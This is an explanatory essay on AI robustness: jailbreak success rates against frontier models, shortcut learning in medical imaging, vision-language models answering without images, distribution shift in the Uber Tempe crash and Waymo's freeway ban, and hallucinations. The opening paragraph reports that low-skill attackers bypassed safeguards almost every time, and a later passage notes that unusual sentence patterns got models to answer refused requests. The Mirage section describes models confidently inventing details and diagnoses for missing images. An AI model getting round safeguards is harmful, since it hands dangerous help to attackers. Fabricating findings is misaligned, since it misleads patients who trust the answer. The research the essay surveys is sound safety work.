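The last objection is that models are already getting harder to attack, whether through better safeguards, larger size or longer reasoning. Rando and colleagues accept this for typical attacks but doubt it for the worst ones. Progress is uneven. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that attackers with little skill got past the built-in safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98% to 100% of the time, and that a public jailbreak for the previous model still worked unchanged. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the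 chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons would succeed at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. But attackers can try again. If attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 50 would succeed would be about 51% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 95% for Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts are not independent, and a company may close an account after a few of them, so the true figures could be much lower.

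## What did medical imaging models learn instead of disease, and do language models take similar shortcuts?

A model can fail without any attacker if it has learned a shortcut, a rule based on a spurious correlation instead of the one its developers intended. A shortcut may stop working as soon as the source of the images changes, for example when a hospital uses a model trained on another hospital's patients. Some of the best-known cases come from medical imaging, because hospitals differ in their scanners, their patients and the way they label images.

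### A network that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. They collected 158,323 images from three American hospital systems:

| Hospital system | X-rays | With pneumonia | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 1,353 | 1.2% |
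| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 14,515 | 34.2% |
| Indiana University | 3,807 | 39 | 1.0% |

The patients and the labelling both contributed to the difference. Most of Mount Sinai's images came from portable machines, which staff used on inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's patients were outpatients. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's images from written reports also counted a case as positive when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

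The researchers measured performance by AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with the disease than to a randomly chosen one without it, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two systems, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. The 0.931 was misleading, as Zech and colleagues showed by testing the same network on each system separately, where it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. Pooling the patients raised the score because a network that can tell the hospitals apart can rank nearly every Mount Sinai patient above nearly every NIH patient.

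The study's own counts show how much this helps. Imagine a program that ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai image a higher score than every NIH image. Let a be the share of pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai, and b the share of images without pneumonia that come from NIH:

a = 14,515 / 15,868 ≈ 0.915
b = 110,767 / 138,648 ≈ 0.799

The program ranks a pair correctly when the pneumonia image comes from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH, which has probability ab. It ties when both come from the same place:

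AUC = ab + ½[a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b] = (a + b)/2 ≈ 0.857

Zech and colleagues ran such a program on their test images, and it scored 0.861. This was higher than the real network's score at either hospital alone, even though the program used no medical information.

A network trained to identify the hospital was right for over 99.9% of images from NIH and Mount Sinai and 95.6% of those from Indiana. It relied partly on the metal tokens that technicians use to mark left and right. Covering the tokens would not have been enough, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 of them on average were each sufficient to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. A network could also tell Mount Sinai's inpatients from its emergency patients in all 6,254 test images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored one department's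 images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

A network that can recognise the hospital does not necessarily use it to predict pneumonia. To test this, the team drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% and changed only how the cases were divided:

| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC on new images from both | AUC at Indiana |
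|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the hospital an image came from was unrelated to the diagnosis, the network did equally well on images from the hospitals it was trained on and on images from Indiana. The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on images from its training hospitals, but it never improved on those from Indiana. It is less certain whether the shortcut also made the network worse on the Indiana images, because they included only 39 cases of pneumonia and the margins of error around its scores are therefore wide and overlap.

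In the original comparison, the pooled network scored 0.815 in Indiana, at least as high as its score within either of the hospitals that supplied its training data. The main problem was therefore the inflated 0.931, which overstated how well the network could pick out sick patients within a hospital. The network had raised that score by recognizing which hospital a patient was in, which doesn't help a doctor at Mount Sinai, who already knows.

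### COVID-19 and the left-right marker

Two years later, many groups repeated the mistake in a more extreme form. They built COVID-19 detectors using positive X-rays all from one collection and negative X-rays all from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such detectors to find out what they had learned.

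DeGrave and colleagues' first dataset combined 408 positive images, mostly taken from figures in scientific papers, with 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. The second, meant to be fairer, had 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images from hospitals in one region of Spain, though still from two separate collections. Detectors trained on either dataset had an AUC above 0.99 on new images from the same dataset, but only 0.70 and 0.76 when tested on the other. Guessing scores 0.5, so the detectors lost about half or more of their advantage over chance.

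Figures in papers probably show unusually clear cases, which might explain the gap even if the networks had learned no shortcut. The team therefore relabelled the Spanish images, counting as positive only those in which a radiologist saw signs of COVID-19. The gap remained, as it did when they used simpler networks.

Editing the images gave the most direct evidence. Heat maps of influential pixels had highlighted the left-right markers, so the team swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The detector's estimate for the negative image rose from about one in a million to almost even odds. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size had much less effect. The estimate for the positive image fell but stayed above 98%, so the detector was also using something other than the marker. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they usually appeared in the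 positive collection, also raised the estimate.

The detectors had probably also learned something about the disease. When DeGrave and colleagues trained another network to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones, it changed the markers and the edges of the image, but it also changed the lungs in ways a radiologist would recognise.

A test at a second hospital may miss a shortcut that works in both places. Patients' positions differed between positive and negative images in much the same way in both of the team's datasets, so shortcuts may also account for part of the 0.70 and 0.76. Zech and colleagues gave a more worrying example. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, and a network may learn to detect the tube, which is much easier to see. This shortcut would work at any hospital that treats collapsed lungs, but it would fail for untreated patients, who most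 need the diagnosis.

Janizek told Physics World in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that new network designs had made little difference, while better data had "a very sizable impact". He and DeGrave recommended that each hospital contribute both positive and negative cases. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a later study, supports this advice. It describes networks that are each built to detect one kind of shortcut. Tests with these networks showed that image sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, a popular public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Each network checks for only one kind of shortcut, so a dataset that passes may still contain others.

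### Failures hidden in an average

A label such as "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour that look different and may need different treatment. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) examines what happens when a model does well on the label as a whole but badly on one of the kinds within it. The chest tube shows how an average can hide this. Suppose that 80% of the X-rays with a collapsed lung also show a tube, and that a model finds 95% of those cases but only 55% of the rest:

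0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 55% = 87%

The 87% looks respectable, although the model misses almost half of the untreated patients.

The study used three ways to find such groups. Experts can add the missing, finer labels to the test images and score the model on each group separately. They can also look through the model's errors for patients with something in common. Or a program can cluster the images by appearance and compare the model's performance across clusters, which needs no extra labels. The researchers found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important groups.

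Each method has a weakness. Experts can label only the groups they think of, a person reviewing errors may miss a pattern, and a cluster may not correspond to anything medical. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) adds that the information hospitals record, such as age or sex, does not always match the groups on which a model fails.

### Two remedies

Worst-group training changes what the developer asks the network to minimise. With θ for the weights and L for the loss:

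ordinary training: choose θ to minimise the mean of L over all examples
worst-group training: choose θ to minimise the largest of the groups' mean losses

In the COVID-19 case, the groups would be the four combinations of collection and diagnosis. A network that relied on the left-right marker would do very badly on positive patients from the "negative" collection, so training would concentrate on those patients. The formula resembles adversarial training, except that it targets the group of patients with the worst results instead of the most harmful change to the pixels.

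This method, called GroupDRO, has little to correct when a network fits its training data too closely. In 2019 Shiori Sagawa and colleagues pointed out that a large network can fit every training example almost perfectly, which brings the loss near zero in all groups, including the worst one. When they also limited how closely the network could fit its training data, accuracy on the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on two image tasks and one language task. The developer must also know the groups in advance, though *Beyond Metadata* lists newer methods that need fewer group labels, for instance by giving more weight to examples that a first model got wrong.

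Invariant prediction looks for features that mean the same thing everywhere. Let Φ(x) be the features that a network extracts from an image x. Training favours features for which the chance of disease is equal at every hospital:

P(disease | Φ(x)) at hospital 1 = P(disease | Φ(x)) at hospital 2

A metal token would fail this test if it accompanied pneumonia at only one hospital. But so might a genuine sign of disease. Suppose that a certain shadow on the lung is ten times as common in people with pneumonia as in people without it. The shadow then multiplies the odds of pneumonia by ten at both of the hospitals that Zech and colleagues studied:

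Mount Sinai: (14,515 / 27,881) × 10 ≈ 5.2, or a chance of about 84%
NIH: (1,353 / 110,767) × 10 ≈ 0.12, or a chance of about 11%

The shadow means the same thing medically, but it was more likely to indicate pneumonia at Mount Sinai because the disease was so much more common there. Developers would first have to balance the numbers of sick and healthy patients at each hospital, which alone would remove most of the benefit of learning the shortcut.

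Invariant prediction did poorly in the best-known comparison. In 2020 Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, two of the four people who had proposed a leading version of it, tested it alongside more than a dozen other methods on image datasets, putting the same effort into tuning each one. On average, no method beat carefully tuned ordinary training by more than about one percentage point. The result is more convincing because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had reason to hope for a better one.

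Neither remedy could have fixed the COVID-19 detectors. When one collection has only positive patients and the other only negative ones, two of the four groups are empty, so worst-group training has no examples from them to use. DeGrave and colleagues made a similar point about methods that train a network to ignore where an image came from. If the source matches the diagnosis perfectly, a network that discards all information about the source must also discard the diagnosis.

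### Answering questions about missing images

Vision-language models can answer questions about an X-ray, and a researcher can test whether they need the X-ray by leaving it out. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, wrote 200 questions about images in 20 subjects and sent them to leading models of late 2025 without any images. On average, the models described details of the missing image, with no sign of doubt, more than 60% of the time. With the extra instructions that testers commonly add, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

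For each of several kinds of image, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis without supplying the image. The findings it invented often included heart attacks and skin cancer. A patient whose photograph fails to upload could therefore still receive a confident diagnosis.

Asadi and colleagues then removed the images from six standard tests of visual understanding, and four models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy on average. This figure exaggerates how well they did because it includes lucky guesses. One test consists of yes-or-no questions about radiology images, where a model that normally gets 80% right would keep more than 60% of its accuracy by guessing at random.

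The team took a language model with only three billion weights, which cannot process images, and trained it on the questions and answers of ReXVQA, the largest public test of chest X-ray understanding. On test questions it had not seen, it outscored all the leading vision-language models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Guessing cannot explain this result. The model had trained on questions from the same test, which the radiologists had not, so it could have learned the habits of the people and programs that wrote them. Since it could not have learned to read X-rays, a high score on ReXVQA does not prove that a model can read them.

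Some of the advantage may come from having seen the questions before. Asadi and colleagues found that mentioning a test's name significantly raised the models' accuracy. GPT-5.1 also did worse on most kinds of question when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without saying so. Test designers often use this kind of guessing to find and remove questions that don't need the image, so they have probably missed many. The researchers acknowledged that they had not established why the results differed.

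To clean three of the tests, they removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without its image. This removed 74% to 77% of the questions, but some would have gone by chance. On a question with five options, the probability that at least one of three independent guessers is right is

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

On the cleaned version of MMMU-Pro, a general test, the models still answered 67% to 73% of questions correctly when given the images, so they were clearly using the images. On a cleaned microscopy test, GPT-5.1 fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing. A score below chance suggests that the cleaning selected questions whose wording points to a wrong answer, as well as questions that need the image.

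### Do the models use the image when they have it?

A model that can answer without an image may still use one when it is there, so removing the image can't show whether the model uses it. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) instead replaced the image with another patient's. They used 2,548 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an X-ray shows a certain finding. A correct answer should stay the same when the new patient has the same status for that finding, and change when the status is the opposite; they tested both kinds of swap.

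| Model | Accuracy | Correct answers that changed when they should have stayed | Correct answers that changed when they should have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |

The top three models used the image, though unreliably. Mistral's answers changed about as often when the finding stayed the same as when it was reversed. LLaVA-Med, a model built for medicine, answered "yes" to everything.

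Accuracy alone would not have separated these cases. A language model given only the questions scored 55.3%, higher than Mistral and LLaVA-Med. On one set of 452 questions it scored 91.8% and beat every model that used the image, because the right answer to all of them was "yes".

A model may have a low rate in the last column because it reads X-rays poorly, not because it falls back on the text. Lotfinia and colleagues tested an ordinary image classifier that received no text, and it changed only 59.5% of its answers when it should have changed them all. On 200 balanced cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored 50% to 73%. All of the models were open, so the results may not apply to the strongest commercial models.

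Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested commercial models on 175 questions from the image quiz of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Clinicians had picked questions that nobody should be able to answer without the picture. GPT-5 answered 66.3% correctly with the images and 37.7% without them. Guessing would give 20%. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without images because it usually declined to answer, as a doctor would want.

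Gu and colleagues then replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. These should be easier to rule out, and GPT-5's accuracy did rise to 90.9% when it had the images. Without them, its accuracy fell to 20%, the same as guessing. GPT-5 had apparently relied on an association between the question and its original options, possibly because the quiz is online and was in its training data.

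In another test, they replaced the picture in each of 40 questions with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy dropped from 83.3% to 51.7%, which the researchers took as a sign of brittle shortcuts. But a model that ignored the pictures would have kept giving the old answers and scored close to zero, whereas GPT-5 followed the new picture about half the time. The researchers also acknowledged that some of the new pictures may have been harder to interpret.

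How much an image adds also depends on the questions. *MedRealMM* (2026) introduces a test built from real online consultations in China, selected because the patient's photographs mattered to the doctor's reply. Adding the photographs raised the scores of leading models by 14 to 20 points, in some cases nearly doubling them.

### Clues in the answer options

Students have long known that the longest option in a multiple-choice question is often the right one, because the examiner has taken care to make it precise. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, looked for such clues in six sets of medical image questions, 7,706 in all. They gave 13 configurations of open models different parts of each question:

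| What the model received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.6% |
| Question and options | 54.0% |
| Image and options | 43.8% |
| Options only | 29.7% |

Adding the image raised the models' accuracy by less than nine points over the text alone. The 54% they scored from text alone need not come from shortcuts, since a doctor would also use a description of a patient's symptoms. Relying on clues in the answer options is harder to justify. To measure the effect of these clues, the researchers edited the options while keeping the image, the medical content and the right answer the same. Making the options more equal in length in 306 questions lowered accuracy by 6.6 points. Removing words such as "always" and "never" from wrong options in 101 questions lowered it by 3.5 points, and removing telltale phrases about location in another 101 lowered it by 4.8.

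After the length edits, models chose the lengthened wrong option 9.5 points more often and the untouched wrong options 2.9 points less often. If the edits had simply made the questions harder to understand, the extra errors should have spread across all the wrong options. The models had evidently been using length as a clue.

Wang and colleagues filtered and repaired the questions to produce a harder set of 1,000, on which accuracy fell to 5.2% without the image. Guessing on a five-option question gives 20%, so this score reflects both how the team selected the questions and how well it removed the clues. With the complete input, accuracy was 26.6%, slightly lower than the 28.5% that models reached without the question text. Problems with the questions or data were the largest category in a sample of 70 errors, accounting for 29 of them. The researchers say their results do not imply that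 models never use images, and they call the new set "shortcut-mitigated" rather than free of shortcuts.

### Shortcuts in text alone

Tests of language understanding had similar problems before 2020. For example, a word such as "nobody" could give away that one sentence contradicted another. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) looked for a subtler shortcut, in which a model links a sentence's grammar to its topic.

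The researchers built a training set of 21,606 statements about pairs such as Paris and France. Each kind of fact, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a book, always appeared in its own sentence pattern, defined by the order of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. The wording itself did not indicate the topic. They then trained models from OLMo-2, a family of open language models, on these statements and tested the models with the patterns swapped.

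| OLMo-2 model | Usual pattern | Usual pattern, key words replaced by opposites | Usual pattern, random words | Another topic's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 93% | 90% | 24% | 42% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 90% | 22% | 51% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 93% | 13% | 40% |

Reversing the sentence's meaning hardly affected accuracy, but changing its grammatical pattern cut accuracy by about half. The models closely resemble the COVID-19 detectors, which had also learned from data in which an irrelevant feature matched the topic perfectly. The paper's best-known example, in which a model answers "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" with "France", is less typical, because random words usually made the models fail.

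Ordinary training data rarely contains such a perfect link, so the researchers also tested models they had not trained. For each task, they divided the prompt patterns into those a model answered correctly and those it failed, then reworded both. On one test of whether a message is positive or negative, OLMo-2 scored 85% on rewordings of patterns it had answered correctly and 48% on rewordings of those it had failed. GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%. But a model will usually do worse on rewordings of prompts it has already failed, whatever the reason, so this is weak evidence of a grammatical shortcut. Shaib and colleagues also called their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, because they could not confirm what those models had been trained on. They reported that an unusual sentence pattern sometimes got a model to answer a request it would normally refuse.

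### In the model, in the test, or both?

A shortcut can be a fault in the model, which has learned a rule that fails elsewhere, or in the test, which lets a model score well without the skill the test is meant to measure. The pneumonia study had both faults, since the network learned to use the hospital as a cue and doing so raised its score on the pooled test.

Language model researchers clearly took up the warning about tests directly. Wang and colleagues, for example, cite both the pneumonia and the COVID-19 studies. The warning also led researchers to the right experiments. DeGrave and colleagues had edited a marker while leaving the lungs alone, and language model researchers similarly found clues by changing the length of an option or swapping one patient's X-ray for another's. Education researchers had described clues in multiple-choice questions decades earlier, so the idea did not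 come only from vision.

The evidence about the models themselves is more mixed. Some medical models ignore the image, while others use it and perform better as a result. It is also harder to tell whether a general model has learned a shortcut than it was for a classifier. Nobody intended the pneumonia network to recognise hospitals, but a language model is supposed to use context, such as an umbrella that suggests rain.

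Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, studied cases in which such evidence misleads a model, for example when a person holds an umbrella in bright sunshine. They started with 11,225 questions about everyday images that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, from a pool of 55,911 that it had mostly answered correctly. GPT-4o and then human reviewers picked out errors that seemed to come from a misleading feature. The team generated new images with and without that feature, and kept 124 cases in which the feature lowered at least one model's accuracy by 30 points or more. These cases show that general models have such weaknesses, but not how common they are, because the researchers searched for them.

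When Yang and colleagues added a warning about misleading features to GPT-4o's prompt, its accuracy on the original 124 images rose from 16% to 42%, about what guessing would give. Further training helped more. They trained a small Qwen model on generated images of some of the misleading features, and its accuracy on features left out of that training rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, though on only about 25 original images. The classic remedies had needed a list of the groups or hospitals involved, but this model seemed to learn a general habit of looking at the whole scene. It also lost about 14% of its accuracy on ordinary questions, where cues such as an umbrella for rain are usually reliable.

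## How did driving perception shape ideas about distribution shift, and do they fit language models?

Researchers often use driving to explain distribution shift because a car on a public road meets weather, streets and behaviour that nobody could list in advance, whereas a hospital can list its scanners and the patients it usually treats. Driving also makes it easy to separate the several kinds of shift that the term covers.

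### Three ways the data can change

Let x be a camera image and y the right answer for it, such as "cyclist ahead" or "stop". Let p₀ stand for probabilities in the training data and p₁ for probabilities on the road:

inputs change: p₁(x) ≠ p₀(x), but p₁(y | x) = p₀(y | x)
label frequencies change: p₁(y) ≠ p₀(y), but p₁(x | y) = p₀(x | y)
the relation changes: p₁(y | x) ≠ p₀(y | x)

Night and fog change the input images. A pedestrian in fog should still be labelled a pedestrian, but a network trained on images from clear days has been trained on few examples in which pedestrians appear as grey shapes.

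Label frequencies can differ between cities. Suppose cyclists are 1% of road users in one city and 20% in another, and look the same in both. The difference matters when an image is unclear. If a cyclist is four times as likely as any other road user to appear as a certain blurred shape, that shape is a cyclist about 4% of the time in the first city and 50% of the time in the second.

A new road rule changes which action is correct for a given image. If a city bans right turns at red lights, the same picture of a red light and an empty junction now requires a different action. Even a network that had learned the old rule perfectly would choose the wrong one. A program that looks for unfamiliar images would not detect the problem, because the images have not changed.

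*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines several finer types of shift. In one, the relation to the label changes for some features but not for others. A driving program trained where traffic jams happen only by day may learn to link bright light with congestion, and then misjudge a jam at night. In another, a category is missing from the training data, so that p₀(y) = 0 but p₁(y) > 0. A classifier that has seen only cats and dogs has to label a monkey as one or the other.

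### What the car in Tempe computed

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Nobody had tampered with anything, unlike in the experiments with altered stop signs. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data and published a timeline in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

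| Seconds before impact | Label given to the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, switching several times | Staying still or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
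| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph, but the software failed to predict her path correctly. Whenever it changed her label, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, and it predicted that an unknown object would stay where it was. When a label lasted long enough, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. Until the last 1.2 seconds, no prediction put her fully in the car's path, although she was walking steadily towards it.

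The designers had also assumed that pedestrians cross at crosswalks. The software could predict a crossing elsewhere from a person's speed and direction, but only if it kept labelling that person a pedestrian, and it never gave the woman that label.

Distribution shift may explain part of the crash, since a person pushing a bicycle at night may have been rare in the classifier's training images. But the assumption that people cross only at crosswalks was a design decision that contradicted what Uber had already seen. Its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and the company had used motorised dummies to train them to expect jaywalking. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

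After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's history when its label changed and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In the company's simulation, a version from September 2018 recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. That version had several changes, so the simulation can't show which one would have saved her.

### The other causes

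The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second in any emergency that needed braking beyond a set limit, so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. The software did not warn the operator when the wait began. After that second, braking within the limit could no longer prevent the collision, so the software sounded an alert and planned only a gentle slowdown. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because it feared false alarms would make the car brake violently.

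Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Volvo's system avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. The agency also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. The company had cut the number of operators per car from two to one about five months earlier, and it rarely checked the videos of operators at work. Other contributing factors were Arizona's weak oversight and the pedestrian's decision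 to cross where she did, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement. The software's errors were fatal because the operator was distracted and other safeguards that should have caught them were missing or switched off.

### Damaged images and unknown objects

Researchers had started to build tests for unusual conditions before the crash, and many more followed. In 2019 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich took ImageNet's test photographs and damaged them in 15 ways, including noise, blur, snow, frost and fog, each at five strengths. They compared a network's errors on each kind of damage with AlexNet's:

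corruption error = (network's error rates, summed over five strengths) / (AlexNet's, summed the same way)

They then averaged this over the 15 kinds of damage. ResNet-50, a network from 2015, scored 76.7%, so it made about 23% fewer errors than AlexNet on damaged images. Progress on the standard test had carried over only in part, since ResNet-50 made 45% fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images, with an error rate of 23.9% compared with 43.5%.

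This benchmark measures average performance under ordinary damage, which can differ greatly from performance under attack. In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) cite Hendrycks and Dietterich's finding that a defence attackers had already broken still helped considerably with ordinary damage.

The benchmark covers only changes in inputs, and only those its designers thought of. Adding fog to a photograph also fails to reproduce many of fog's effects on a street, such as other drivers slowing down.

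Other researchers worked on objects that a program has no label for. In segmentation, a program assigns every pixel to a category such as road, car or person. If a sofa has fallen off a truck, the program has to force the sofa's pixels into one of these categories. Fishyscapes, a 2019 benchmark, pasted unfamiliar objects into street scenes and tested whether programs could mark those pixels as unknown.

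Recognising that something is unfamiliar helps only if the designers have chosen a safe response to it. In Tempe, Uber's software labelled the woman an unknown object several times, and each time it predicted that she would stay still.

### Detectors and their false alarms

An out-of-distribution detector decides whether a whole input is too unlike the training data to trust the network's answer. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), which compares 21 such detectors on 56 differently trained versions of one network, describes the general method. The detector computes a score S(x) and compares it with a threshold λ:

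accept the answer if S(x) ≥ λ; otherwise flag the input

The simplest score for detecting unfamiliar inputs, which Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel tested in 2016, is the network's highest softmax probability. Networks tend to be less confident on unfamiliar images. But the probabilities must add up to one over the known categories, so a network can give an image of a monkey a 99% chance of being a dog. Raising the confidence threshold for accepting an input catches more unfamiliar inputs but also rejects more ordinary ones.

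False alarms become a serious problem when novel scenes are rare. Suppose that 1 scene in 1,000 is novel, and that a detector catches 95% of novel scenes but also flags 5% of ordinary ones. Out of 100,000 scenes, 100 are novel and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 ordinary scenes:

share of alarms that are right = 95 / (95 + 4,995) ≈ 1.9%

At a 5% false alarm rate, a car that checked one scene a second would raise about 180 false alarms an hour. For half of its alarms to be right, that rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. Researchers often report a detector's AUC, which does not depend on how rare novel inputs are, so a detector can score well on a benchmark and still be useless on the road.

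How much false alarms matter depends on how the system responds to them. A car can slow down slightly fifty times for every real hazard, but braking hard that often would be unacceptable. Uber faced this problem when it delayed emergency braking, which left the car dependent on an operator who wasn't watching.

### Waymo's record in 2026

Driverless cars have improved greatly since 2018. The robotaxi company Waymo has published safety data on more than 100 million miles driven without a human driver, in which its cars had far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. These are the company's own figures, but they cover far more driving than any test possible in 2018.

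In an order of 11 November 2026, however, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling the company's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Three cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, and a separate incident on Highway 280 had involved highway patrol vehicles (Technopolis News, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*, 2026). The department had already imposed a restriction after similar incidents in May, and Waymo had taken steps to correct the problem. The November order applied only to California, but Waymo chose to stop freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

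The safety record and the ban are compatible because active freeway closures make up a small part of all driving, so cars can fail in them repeatedly with little effect on an average over all miles. A closure also combines several kinds of shift. Cones and trucks change the image, and the painted lines no longer show where a car may drive. Calling the closures "out of distribution" might explain the first failures, but Waymo knew about the problem after May, and the term doesn't explain why the corrections failed.

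### What is unfamiliar to a language model?

A foggy street is plainly new to a classifier trained on clear days, but a language model's training data is too large for anyone to know exactly what it lacks. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) gives this as the main reason there has been little research on detecting unfamiliar inputs to language models.

*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids the problem by training a small model from scratch on children's stories written by GPT-4, which should contain no spelling mistakes. The researchers then misspelled a chosen percentage of the words in new stories, so they knew in advance how far the text departed from the training data. Outsiders can't do this with a commercial model whose training data is secret.

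Language models also go through several stages of training, each with its own data. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, therefore propose a separate test for each stage k:

x is out of distribution for stage k if p_k(x) < τ_k

Here p_k(x) is the probability of the input in that stage's data, and τ_k is a threshold. A programming request in an odd format may resemble many web pages but none of the examples used to train the model to follow instructions. The model may be able to write the program but still fail to do what the user asked. Adding more varied instructions to the training data might fix this, but collecting more web pages would not.

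In language, too, the right answer to the same input can change. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the example of a negative word that becomes slang for something good. A simpler example is a question about who holds a public office, because the right answer can change after an election while the wording stays the same. As with the new rule about red lights, a detector that looks for unfamiliar wording can't find the problem. The model needs newer information, for example from a search engine.

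A change in how people use a model can matter too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that the setting in which a language model works includes the form of the interaction and the user's goals, and that a test's scoring rule is part of what the test measures. When a model does well on multiple-choice questions but badly in a long conversation, the format, the task and the standard of success have all changed. The term "distribution shift" covers all three changes but doesn't identify which of them caused the failure.

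### When should a model decline to answer?

For a language model, checking whether an answer is likely to be right is often more useful than checking whether the input is new. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. The input was ordinary, since questions about birthdays are common on the web, but the model lacked the answer.

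Kalai and colleagues traced such made-up answers, usually called hallucinations, to errors of classification. Imagine a test in which half of the statements are valid and half are plausible errors. A language model can take this test if a program counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The researchers proved that, approximately,

rate of errors in what the model writes ≥ 2 × its error rate on the test

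The exact result subtracts two terms. One is small when possible errors far outnumber valid statements, as with birthdays, where each person has 364 wrong dates. The other is small when the model's probabilities match the training data well.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has not learned. The number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data gives an estimate of how many never appear. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, the theory predicts that a model fresh from pretraining will make up at least 20% of the birthdays it gives. Someone with the data can count these facts before testing the model. The prediction does not apply to a model that says "I don't know", and developers can train a model to do that.

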